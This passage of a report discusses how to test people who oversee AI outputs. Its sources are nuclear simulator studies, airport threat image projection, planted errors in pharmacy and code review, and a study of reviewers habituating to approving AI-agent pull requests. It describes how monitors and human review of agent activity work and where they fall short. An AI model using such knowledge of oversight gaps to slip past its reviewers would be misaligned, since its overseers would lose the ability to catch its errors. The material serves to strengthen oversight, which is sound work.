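| Type of task | Trials | Unsatisfactory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | 2,771 | 16 | 0.58% |
| Diagnosis and planning a response | 5,485 | 39 | 0.71% |
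| Operating the controls | 3,463 | 47 | 1.36% |
| Communicating outside the control room | 1,072 | 15 | 1.40% |
| Not classified | 12,993 | 70 | 0.54% |
| All | 25,784 | 187 | 0.73% |

A hospital can't use the 0.58 per cent figure to estimate how often its pharmacists will miss an AI error. The figure comes from trained crews doing mostly rehearsed tasks, usually with working instruments and written procedures. Instructors from the same organisation also gave the ratings, and a poor rating can trigger an automatic email to the plant's managers, which gives instructors some reason to be lenient.

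Failure rates also vary widely around the average, depending on conditions. Azarm and colleagues looked at tasks that involve operating the controls. Crews failed in 14 of 1,970 trials (0.7 per cent) when none of five adverse conditions applied. They failed in 13 of 96 (14 per cent) when the task was non-standard and they couldn't undo a mistake, and in 5 of 16 when they also had several demands on them at once.

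The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Azarm and colleagues chose the five conditions partly for their high failure rates in the same data, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. The 5 failures in 16 trials may all come from one scenario, since Nelson and colleagues report a single scenario with those numbers. Still, a test made up only of routine cases would give a hospital a false sense of security.

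Analysts use such rates to estimate the risk of failing at a longer job. Azarm and colleagues did this for "feed and bleed", an emergency way to cool a reactor that has lost its normal supply of feedwater. They split the operation into 11 critical tasks, estimated a failure rate of between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent for each, and calculated a rate of about 3 to 4 per cent for the whole operation. Two of the 11 estimates rest on only 23 trials with no failures, so they depend heavily on the analysts' prior assumptions.

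The database is large, but it covers about 2,000 objectives with an average of 13 trials each, which is too few to estimate the failure rate for any one objective precisely. Even if all 13 crews meet an objective, the true failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Analysts therefore pool results from objectives with similar conditions. A hospital that describes its scenarios in the same way from the start could also pool its results, or share them with other hospitals.

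### When the readings are false

Most of these exercises test whether crews respond correctly to accurate readings. Supervising an AI also means noticing when the information is wrong. In 2010, the malicious software Stuxnet took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while making the displays show normal operation. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested how licensed reactor operators respond to that kind of deception.

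A pilot study put one crew of two operators in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The crew faced two kinds of coolant leak, one from valves that slowly opened and one from a relief valve stuck open. Each kind occurred once with accurate readings and twice with some readings falsely normal. Other malfunctions in between made it harder for the operators to anticipate the leaks.

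The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, and ratings of workload and performance didn't differ significantly between true and false readings. But the simulator's automatic safety systems had also acted, so the safe outcome doesn't show that the operators would have coped alone or that they had recognised the false readings. In interviews after the runs, before they knew the purpose of the study, they did mention that something was wrong with the indicators in a few scenarios, and after one they joked that it could be a cyber-attack.

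The study used a single crew, so it can't show how well operators in general detect false readings. The runs with true readings also came first, while the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, which probably made those runs seem harder. On the first day of runs the operators tried to diagnose each fault, but later they just followed the procedures, as they would at a real plant, where diagnosis comes after the crew has made the reactor safe.

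The tester needs to score the outcome separately from what the operators noticed. Requiring an early diagnosis would have penalized the operators for doing their job properly, and recording only whether the core stayed cool would have left out whether they noticed the deception.

Adams and colleagues recommend a full day of practice on the simulator, a crew of at least three, all the usual procedures within reach, and someone to play staff elsewhere in the plant. They would also change the recruitment material so that operators don't arrive with a theory about the study's purpose.

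Such theories can influence what people suspect. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes a study in which eight reactor operators each worked alone on four faults that could have been technical or caused by an attack. Before the last two faults, they received a warning about a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to their ratings of workload, confidence or understanding. But Nystad lists four occasions when operators raised a concern about an attack, all of them after the warning. This is only a hint of an effect, because the concerns came from just three operators.

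Without a warning or relevant experience, people can take a long time to consider deception. Nystad also describes five air traffic controllers who worked through increasingly strange radar pictures. They suspected an attack only in the last scenario, in which the intruders put a message on the screen.

### Designing an exercise for AI operators

Operators need to be tested in exercises because they may not act as they say they would. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recalls pilots who said that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but who shut one down when they received such an alert in a simulator. The pharmacist's simulator could be a copy of the ordering software with stored patient records, a telephone and someone to play the doctors.

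The hospital first chooses which failures to rehearse. It can draw on errors that staff have caught, complaints from wards and the supplier's list of known faults. The exercises should include wrong advice, missing warnings, a complete outage and a fault that affects many orders at once. As with the reactor list, the most dangerous failures could be rehearsed every year and the rest every two years.

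Each planted error must be one the AI could really make. The best source is an error from the AI's own records, with the patient's details changed. The designers can also give the AI a faulty input, such as an out-of-date weight, and keep whatever it proposes. An invented error may look different from the AI's usual output or be too absurd to fool anyone. The rest of the session should consist of normal orders, with the pace and alarms of a recorded busy evening.

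Some sessions should contain no AI error. If every session has one, operators will keep looking until they find it and then relax. A US airline rule reproduced by CustomsMobile similarly requires one kind of simulator course to include a flight with strictly normal procedures from departure to arrival, as well as one with abnormal and emergency operations. Sessions without errors also show how often operators stop sound orders.

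Uneventful sessions take up a pharmacist's time without testing whether she catches errors. If half of six yearly sessions are uneventful, three remain for testing. A hospital that can't spare three sessions could make one in four uneventful and vary the number of errors in the others, so that a pharmacist who finds one error can't assume the test is over.

The operators will know they are in a simulator, but they needn't know whether or when an error is coming. The designers can choose the times at random. The invitation can truthfully describe the exercise as practice for a busy shift in which equipment may or may not fail. Staff should agree to this arrangement in advance.

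Before the first session, two pharmacists who won't take part should work through the scenario to confirm that the evidence is available, that a competent person has time to act and that nothing unintended reveals the error. The designers then write down the objectives, deadlines and conditions.

Scoring should rely on the software's log wherever possible, with a second rater for anything that needs judgment, such as the content of a phone call. The debrief comes straight afterwards and should start with neutral requests, such as asking the pharmacist to talk through several orders, including some sound ones. The instructor should reveal the error only after that, because an early question about the AI could prompt the pharmacist to say that she had noticed something.

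The next round needs new cases, and those may be easier or harder than the old ones. To allow for this, the hospital can write two versions and give each to half of the staff first. In this invented example, the scores are the percentages of errors caught:

| Group | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff | Version A: 80% | Version B: 60% |
| The other half | Version B: 70% | Version A: 70% |

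The top row alone suggests that performance fell by 20 points, and the bottom row alone suggests that it didn't change. If the two groups are equally skilled, both rows are consistent with version A being 10 points easier and performance falling by 10 points between spring and autumn. Without the swap, the hospital couldn't have separated the two effects.

### One scenario from start to score sheet

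Suppose the hospital wants to rehearse a broken data link. At 18:30 in the simulation, new laboratory results stop reaching the AI. They still appear in the patients' records, but the AI keeps using old results and showing its usual green tick.

The session runs from 18:00 to 20:30 and contains 100 orders. The fault makes two of them dangerous. At 19:05 the AI proposes a blood thinner twice a day, although a kidney result from 18:50 shows that the patient should have it only once a day. The nurse is due to give the first of the extra doses at 19:45. At 19:50 the AI proposes too high a dose of an antibiotic for another patient whose kidney function has also worsened, and the nurse is due to give it at 20:20. Of the 98 sound orders, five have unusual doses with a good reason in the notes.

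The designers record the conditions in advance. No alarm accompanies either error, and both kidney results are one click away. The pharmacist has 40 minutes to deal with the blood thinner and 30 for the antibiotic. The queue is of average length at 19:05 and at its longest at 19:50.

An instructor plays the doctors and the AI support desk, answers after a normal delay and gives no hints. If the pharmacist reports the fault, the support desk promises to look into it, but the AI keeps making the same mistake until the session ends. The antibiotic order then shows whether she has started to check the results herself.

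Her score sheet might look like this:

| Objective | Deadline | What she did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the new kidney result for the blood thinner | Before approving | Opened it at 19:11 | Met |
| Stop the overdose of the blood thinner | 19:45 | Phoned the doctor and corrected the dose at 19:24 | Met |
| Report that the AI used an old result | 19:50 | Told nobody | Not met |
| Check the new kidney result for the antibiotic | Before approving | Never opened it | Not met |
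| Stop the overdose of the antibiotic | 20:20 | Approved it at 19:53 | Not met |
| Let sound orders through | 20:30 | Wrongly stopped 3 of 98 | 3.1% false alarms |

She caught one of the two AI errors. The two failed objectives on the sheet for the antibiotic are one mistake, because she could hardly have stopped the overdose without looking at the result. The tester should count one miss and use the unopened result to explain it.

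Her failure to report is more interesting. She had clear evidence that the AI was using old data, but treated it as a problem with one order. In the debrief, she says she assumed the kidney result had arrived just after the AI made its proposal. That was a reasonable guess, because the screen doesn't show which result the AI used.

One pharmacist's results can't show whether the screen, the training or her habits matter most. If nine of twelve pharmacists stop the blood thinner but only two report the fault, the screen or the reporting rules are more likely to explain the missing reports than anything particular to her. The pass mark is a separate decision.

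### Why exercises must recur

The clearest warning about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and others, which covered several medical centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth.

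The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the doctors had lost skill. As Gan and Gan point out, the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, so if doctors used AI for the patients they considered most at risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Giving the same doctors a fixed set of recorded procedures without AI every few months would separate a change in skill from a change in patients.

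Evidence from aviation suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying hours did. They also cite evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain the physical skills of manual flying better than the mental ones. Checking an AI's work is almost entirely mental, so pharmacists who rely on AI may lose more of their skill than pilots do.

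A more informative AI checker can leave staff less able to catch errors when it fails. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that decide how much practice to pay for. With the least informative checker they compare, staff and checker together detect 86.8 per cent of errors, and staff alone detect 75.0 per cent when the checker first fails. With the most informative checker, they detect 99.3 per cent together, but staff alone detect only 21.5 per cent because the organisation no longer considers routine practice worth its cost. These figures are simulated, not measured, and the gap shrinks to 6 points after ten periods of retraining, but many errors could get through in the meantime.

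Retraining therefore can't replace skill that operators need on the day the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's illustrative calculation, the hospital needs a capability of 1, staff lose 10 per cent of their capability in each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the AI fails now, staff have to rely on their existing skill for the present period and the next three.

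| Capability at the start | Now | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Staff who start at exactly 1 fall short after one period. To have 1 left after three periods, they need to start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. More generally:

starting capability = required capability / q^(L − 1)

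Here q is the share of capability that remains after each period, and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. The starting figure can be lower if staff regain skill by checking orders manually during the outage or if trained help is already on the way.

Capability in this model is the square of an operator's sensitivity (d') minus 0.25, the squared sensitivity of untrained people. To catch 90 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, operators need a capability of 8.31. If they have exactly that capability when the AI fails, they will catch only about 81 per cent of errors three periods later. To still catch 90 per cent by then, they would have to start at about 96 per cent. A hospital that tests its pharmacists just after training should therefore aim higher than the level it needs.

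The 10 per cent loss and the four-period lag are only examples. A hospital can estimate the loss by testing staff without the AI before and after a period with little practice. It can estimate the lag from how long new staff take to become competent.

One pharmacist's scores won't be precise enough for this. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases each time, the standard error of the change in her capability is about 2.2, as large as the loss over three periods in the example. Averaging the results of 25 pharmacists would reduce it to about 0.45, if they lose skill at similar rates.

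Sessions without the AI have to be separate from those with it, because they test different things. A pharmacist may spot an overdose when she works alone but miss it when the AI has put a green tick beside it. If she does poorly in both, she probably needs practice in checking doses before anything else.

### How far to trust a simulator

A perfect record in exercises does not rule out a high miss rate. After ten faultless runs, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that a pharmacist misses no more than about 26 per cent of such errors. The calculation is the same as for clean runs of alarms.

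With three test sessions a year and one error in each, those ten runs would take more than three years. Her skill and the AI would probably have changed by then, so the early runs would be weak evidence of her current performance.

Pooling results across people gives a faster answer, but only for the group. If 30 pharmacists each face three errors in a year and catch all 90, the group's average miss rate is probably below about 3.3 per cent. One of them could still be much worse, because a pharmacist who misses half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching three in a row.

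If the simulator itself changes how people behave, running more exercises won't correct for it. Nelson and colleagues note that operators might do either better or worse in a real control room. Chang and Franklin say that analysts should adjust simulator error rates for differences in stress, crew composition and what counts as success. The size of that adjustment is largely a matter of judgment.

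The pharmacist may expect trouble more in the simulator than on the ward, and this difference is the easiest to check. In an uneventful session, the hospital can measure the share of sound orders she stops and compare it with the share in her normal work. If she stops a larger share in the simulator, her criterion for stopping an order is probably lower there, and her hit rate in the exercise will overstate what she catches on the ward.

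Crews also learn the scenarios. In the SACADA data, Nelson and colleagues found lower failure rates under conditions that crews had met more often, and they suggest that repeated training works. That is plausible, but the common conditions may be easier. Crews may also remember what happened last time, or hear about it from colleagues. If pharmacists who take a scenario in its last week do better than those who took it in the first, they have probably heard about it from the earlier group. Giving crews a new case with the same underlying fault shows whether they have learned to find that kind of error or only memorised the old case.

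Exercises can also improve the skill they measure. Stein reports that practising with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. That is good for patients, but the results then describe people who regularly practise with failures, so a hospital shouldn't apply them to temporary staff who have never taken part.

Park, Boring and Ulrich (2021), in *Use of Microworld Simulator for HRA Data Collection*, had 20 students and 20 licensed operators run a cheaper kind of simulator, a simplified nuclear plant on a tablet. The students made errors in 0.9 per cent of tasks and the operators in 0.6 per cent. The students' error rates rose with their reported workload, but the operators' did not rise significantly. Students are therefore a poor guide to how workload will affect professionals, at least on this simulator.

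The kinds of error also differed. On the tablet, 70 per cent of operators' errors were wrong actions, mostly breaches of the rules, whereas 70 per cent of the errors in a separate set of full-scale simulator data were skipped steps. The two sets involved different procedures, so the simplified display may not be the only cause of the difference. Park and colleagues recommend simple simulators as a complement to full-scale ones.

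A pharmacy has an advantage here because a copy of its software can look exactly like the real thing. The telephone calls, interruptions and consequences for patients are harder to copy. The hospital could use a cheaper laptop version for testing scenarios and frequent practice, and keep the full exercise, with the telephone and the queue, for the scores it relies on.

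## Testing operators during ordinary work

A simulator can't show how people work on an ordinary shift, when real cases are waiting and no exercise is scheduled. Airports have measured this since at least the early 2000s by mixing test items into the real work.

In threat image projection (TIP), an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button, and they immediately see a message showing whether it was fictional. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener inspects the bag again, since it might also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. A message also appears when a screener fails to react in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

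The system records every response, and a screener's score is the share of fictional threats they detect. EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

The score is only a hit rate. Most systems can't produce a matching false-alarm rate, because they record just the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained only harmless items, such as a large bottle of shampoo. A pharmacy could count its false alarms by checking afterwards which of the orders its pharmacists stopped were correct.

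### How many test items a fair score needs

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined how well TIP scores measure individual screeners. They analysed 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 cabin baggage screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. Each event consisted of one fictional threat and the screener's response.

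Some of the difference between two screeners' scores is due to luck, because one may get a gun in plain view while the other gets a knife hidden under a laptop. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting each screener's events into two halves and calculating how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

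About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90 per cent. A reliability of 0.7 is the usual minimum for comparing groups or forming a first impression of a person. When a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

The Spearman–Brown formula, named after two psychologists who each published it in 1910, predicts how reliability rises with the length of a test:

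r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. The formula's predictions closely matched the airport's data. To find the length needed for a given reliability, it can be rearranged:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / [r₁ × (1 − r₂)]

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a k of 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 3.86. So if 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes about 386.

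Suppose a pharmacist reviews 200 of the AI's proposals a day and 2 per cent of them contain a planted error. She gets four test items a day, so it takes 25 working days to give her 100. The table compares the formula's results with the numbers the airport needed in different half-years.

| Reliability | Events by the formula | Events needed at the airport | Working days for the pharmacist, by the formula |
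|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 93 to 189 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 172 | 159 to 324 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 357 to 728 | 97 |

Over the years, the airport needed more events per screener because the screeners' scores became more alike. Their average hit rate rose above 90 per cent, which left little room for the best to score higher than the rest. The average screener had 345 events in half a year. The share of screeners with too few events for a reliability of 0.9 rose from 52 per cent in the first half-year to 100 per cent in the last.

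The pharmacy can't assume that 100 events will be enough, because the number needed depends on how much people differ. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and 100 events, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a reliability of 0.7 implies that true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the pharmacists' true hit rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, 100 events would give a reliability of 0.36, and reaching 0.7 would take about 415 events. The hospital can estimate its own figure after the first month by splitting each pharmacist's results in two, as the researchers did.

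Results with low reliability can still be useful. If all the pharmacists catch close to 60 per cent of planted errors, the scores can't rank them, but the hospital still learns that they miss about 40 per cent.

### Checking the scores against real weapons

Scores on fictional threats are useful only if they reflect how well people find real ones. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

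Buser and colleagues compared the two kinds of result, but their paper is inconsistent about how many covert tests they used. The abstract gives 1,184 tests of 474 screeners, the sample description gives 1,194 tests of 474, and the analysis description gives 1,184 tests of 468. The last pair is probably right because it matches the reported average of 2.53 tests per screener, but a breakdown by item type adds up to 1,483 tests.

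Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in TIP score raised the odds of finding it by 46 per cent according to the paper's results table, or 48 per cent according to its text. If an average screener finds 79 per cent of items, one who scores a standard deviation higher would find about 85 per cent, and one who scores a standard deviation lower about 72 per cent. The relationship is useful, though low scorers still find most real items and high scorers miss some.

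"Predicted" also slightly overstates this result, because the researchers averaged each screener's TIP events from the six months before and after a covert test, so some of the data came from after the test. An earlier study by Mitroff and others found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items in the airport's covert tests. A TIP score of 90 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real weapons. Part of the gap may come from how the airport chose and hid the real items, since results depended heavily on each test's difficulty.

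Covert tests also cover parts of the job that TIP leaves out, such as searching bags by hand. In the pharmacy, a doctor who knows about the test could enter a faulty order in the usual way, while an observer on the ward makes sure that nobody gives the medicine. This would test the AI, the pharmacist and the nurse together. Sixty such tests would show roughly whether pharmacists catch as many errors as expected from their scores on planted items. They would be too few to show whether the pharmacists who score best on planted items also do best in covert tests, because reliably detecting a link as strong as the one at the airport would take more than 300 tests.

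Both kinds of test need careful records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that some airports had not submitted screeners' test results for 2009 to 2014, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required them to. The TSA had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable. GAO auditors observed 26 covert tests for a later review, *Aviation Security*, and concluded that the TSA had improved its testing but needed to base more of the tests on risk. A hospital that planted whatever errors were easiest to write would also be failing to base its tests on risk.

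### Planting errors among an AI's real outputs

Two reports propose this kind of test for people who supervise AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends inserting known-bad outputs into the stream of approvals and measuring whether overseers catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls for AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It cites as precedents airport screening and US medical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results the staff don't know.

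According to Pistillo and colleagues, researchers have tested some companies' automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. One difficulty is that people review very few of the records that monitors flag. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. If the company chose those 50 at random, the monitors would have to flag about 2,000 planted flaws for one to reach a person. Testing the human reviewers therefore means putting flaws directly into their queue, separately from a test of the whole system. Even then, planting flaws in 2 per cent of the 50 records would test reviewers on only one flaw a week, so testing them on 100 would take nearly two years.

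#### Choosing and inserting the errors

The AI's own mistakes are the best source of planted errors, as in simulator exercises. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases that nearly went wrong. Experts first take plenty of time to work out the right answer to each case, and testers then compare it with what operators catch at their normal workload.

A tester can alter a real proposal or insert a complete invented case. Altering a real proposal resembles TIP and leaves everything else on the screen genuine. An invented case is easier to check beforehand, and testers can add sound invented cases to measure false alarms. But a pharmacist could discover that a patient is invented by checking the ward list. Airports have tried both methods. An earlier study found reliable scores for checked luggage, where the system showed complete stored images of bags, but not for cabin baggage,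 where it added threats to images of real bags. The difference may be due to the method or to high hit rates for cabin baggage.

#### Keeping the errors harmless

A planted overdose must never reach a patient. It is safest to show the false dose only on the review screen while the ordering system keeps the real order on hold. A separate block should reject anything on the list of planted items, and if the test software crashes, those items should expire instead of going through. Before the first live day, the hospital should approve a batch of planted errors and confirm that none leaves the pharmacy. It should also exclude urgent orders from the test, because the pharmacist can review the real proposal only after the planted one.

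Software companies need similar protection. Testers need to plant security flaws only in a copy of the code that nobody can release, and check that no colleague or AI agent has reused the flawed code elsewhere.

#### Removing the errors and giving feedback

The planted error should disappear as soon as the pharmacist approves, rejects or holds the order. If it stayed longer, she might phone a doctor about a dose that nobody had ordered. Testers also have to delete it from the patient's record, the pharmacy's statistics and any training data for the AI. Because the error disappears so early, the test measures detection but not escalation, which is easier to rehearse in a simulator.

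The feedback should show the operator the evidence she missed or confirm what she found. The wording matters most when she stops a real order. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who are told no fictional threat is present may conclude that the bag is safe. A message such as "This is a real order, please follow it up" is better than "No test item found".

#### Replacing used items

Staff can learn the planted errors, just as crews learn simulator scenarios. The airport used TIP libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10 per cent of the images every year, but hit rates still rose. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity with the images. A hospital can check whether pharmacists catch more of the old planted errors than of new ones of similar difficulty in the same month.

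Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images first when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. This makes differences between people clearer in the scores, but the average will then drop even if nobody has got worse. To compare one year with the next, the hospital can split a batch of new errors at random, use half this year and save the other half for the next.

### How planted errors can distort the result

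Operators may notice that something looks artificial without noticing what is wrong with it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 X-ray images to which a system had added a threat. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, for example, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65 per cent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats added to a bag.

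These figures may overstate what screeners notice at work, because the researchers had spent an hour teaching them about the flaws. When the screeners gave an overall impression of each image, they rated only 14 per cent as artificial. A hospital can make a similar check by mixing planted errors with genuine AI errors and asking a few pharmacists who aren't taking the test to pick out the planted ones. If they do no better than chance, the planted errors are realistic enough.

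A more basic objection is that planting errors makes errors more common. If one in a thousand of the AI's proposals is wrong, a pharmacist who reviews 200 a day normally gets one error in a five-day week. Planting four errors a day raises that to 21. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so her score will be higher than the share she catches in a normal week.

Whether this extra vigilance matters depends on how long the test lasts. If an airport uses TIP permanently, the vigilance becomes part of the job, and it is one of the reasons for using TIP. A hospital that plants errors for one month and then stops can't assume the score still applies afterwards. As with the simulator, it can look for extra suspicion by comparing the number of sound orders pharmacists stop during that month with the numbers in the months before and after.

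Planted errors can also mislead operators about the AI. If a pharmacist catches the same share of planted and real errors, about 20 of every 21 errors she finds will be planted. Without feedback, she may conclude that the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and trust it too little. With feedback, she may assume that any glaring error is a test and be slow to report a real one. A long run of kidney-related errors may also teach her to check kidney results and neglect everything else.

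Planting errors can also damage trust between staff and managers. Screeners know that TIP monitors them, but a pharmacist who finds out by accident that her employer has been planting errors may well feel trapped. The hospital can tell staff that planted errors will appear, what kinds of decision they will affect and who will see the results, without revealing when. This probably makes staff somewhat more careful than usual, though Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection anyway, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. But staff would find out about a secret programme sooner or later, and would then have good reason to doubt whatever managers told them about the next one.

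### What approval records show

Many organisations already record what operators approve, what they override and how long they take. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking these together with the age of the queue, the number of escalations and the share of planted errors caught. The existing records cover every case and need no planted errors, but they don't include the right answers. They also contain no data on review when an agent runs with automatic approval, because no review takes place.

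As with alarms, a very short review time suggests that the operator didn't check the evidence. A long one is a much weaker sign that they did, because a pharmacist may have spent four minutes studying the order or answering the telephone. The hospital should therefore count the reviews that were too short for a proper check, rather than rely on the average time, which would hide them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies take a sample of AI outputs and record whether a person reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, and whether anyone found them during review, before release or after release. Suppose that reviewers find 20 defects in a thousand AI-written changes, testers find another 5 before release, and customers find 15 afterwards. The reviewers caught 20 of the 40 known defects, but their true hit rate is probably below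 50 per cent because some defects remain undiscovered. The measured hit rate will also be too high for recent months, because customers have had less time to find defects.

### Four hundred code reviewers

The largest relevant study of such records, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), examined pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to public projects on the website GitHub during 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone normally reviews before it is added. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests.

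The table orders reviews by each reviewer's experience with agents and compares the first tenth with the last tenth. The share of comment-only reviews can be calculated from the other two shares.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

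Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two extremes, which is the most striking measure of the trend. They rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. About half of the reviewers (52 per cent) became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues think the rise in approvals is best explained by habituation under a growing workload, meaning that reviewers got used to approving and looked less carefully. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but keep checking as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. Those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

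This argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone with good evidence that an agent has become more reliable can check it less without being complacent. Comments are also a poor measure of checking. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and approvals usually need less explanation than requests for changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rise even if reviewers checked just as much.

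Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners to rank eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. They ranked running the code higher for AI-written requests than for human-written ones, and writing feedback lower. Reviewers can therefore comment less while checking more, which is another reason for caution. The survey compared two kinds of author, not early and late reviews, so it can't show that this happened among the 400 reviewers.

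The study's other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, but it was measured from when the agent submitted the request, so most of the increase may be time spent in a queue. Approvals of human-written requests fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, but that would also be true if the agents had improved.

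Yu and colleagues modelled reviewer experience and calendar date together to separate the effect of experience from improvements in the agents, and found that experience mattered more. The two effects are hard to distinguish because a reviewer's experience increases with time and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would improve the code even if the agent stayed the same.

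Part of the rise could come from the order of events, because a person's first recorded review has to be a first look, while the last may be the final approval of a change that has been through several rounds.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on the quality of the code. A project could fill this gap by planting errors of equal difficulty among each reviewer's early and late requests. If reviewers approved more requests but caught the same share of planted errors, their trust would look justified. If they caught a smaller share, they would be checking less effectively, and the project would have to find out whether the agents had improved enough to make up for it. The project could instead follow approved changes for a few months and count how many needed repairs, which would be less work but slower.

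### What reviewers report about their own checking

Rahman and colleagues found that 65 per cent of survey respondents initially trusted AI-written requests less than human-written ones. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written request until someone had resolved the doubt, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. Yet in the GitHub records, reviewers were approving agents' requests more often than people's by June 2025. The two samples differ, and the agents' requests may have been simpler, but respondents may also have described how they think they should review rather than how they do.

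In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025, 17 developers described four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work. Each shortcut suggests an error that testers could plant.

| Shortcut | An error that would get past it |
|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | The plan is sound, but the code departs from it |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The code passes every test but fails in a case that no test covers |
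| Skimming summaries, file names and function names | A single wrong line sits inside a function with a sensible name |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The code misuses a software library that the reviewer has never used |

Shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. Some of the developers let agents run freely when building a prototype but read every line of important software. Testers should therefore plant errors in work where missing one would matter, and report results separately for each type of error. A team that catches nearly all the errors in its plans but few of the errors that pass its tests needs better tests more than a general reminder to be careful.

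The developers also said they have to review the code again after every correction, because the agent may have changed something else. This repeat review is a good place for a planted error. The reviewer asks the agent to fix one fault, and the new version fixes it but contains another fault in a different file. A reviewer who checks only the requested correction will miss the new fault.

Testers can't tell from review times whether reviewers understood the work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", so his review would probably look thorough in a log. To find such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest choosing some completed work and asking the reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence they used and where they could have stepped in. Testers then score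 how accurate the account is and how long it takes. The pharmacist could do the same for ten of last week's approvals, with the patients' records open but the AI's explanations hidden.

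## Acting on the results

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists catch 84 per cent of planted overdoses. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the other 16 per cent would do if they were real, which a detection score doesn't measure. The hospital should set a pass mark before anyone sees the results.

### A pass mark based on harm

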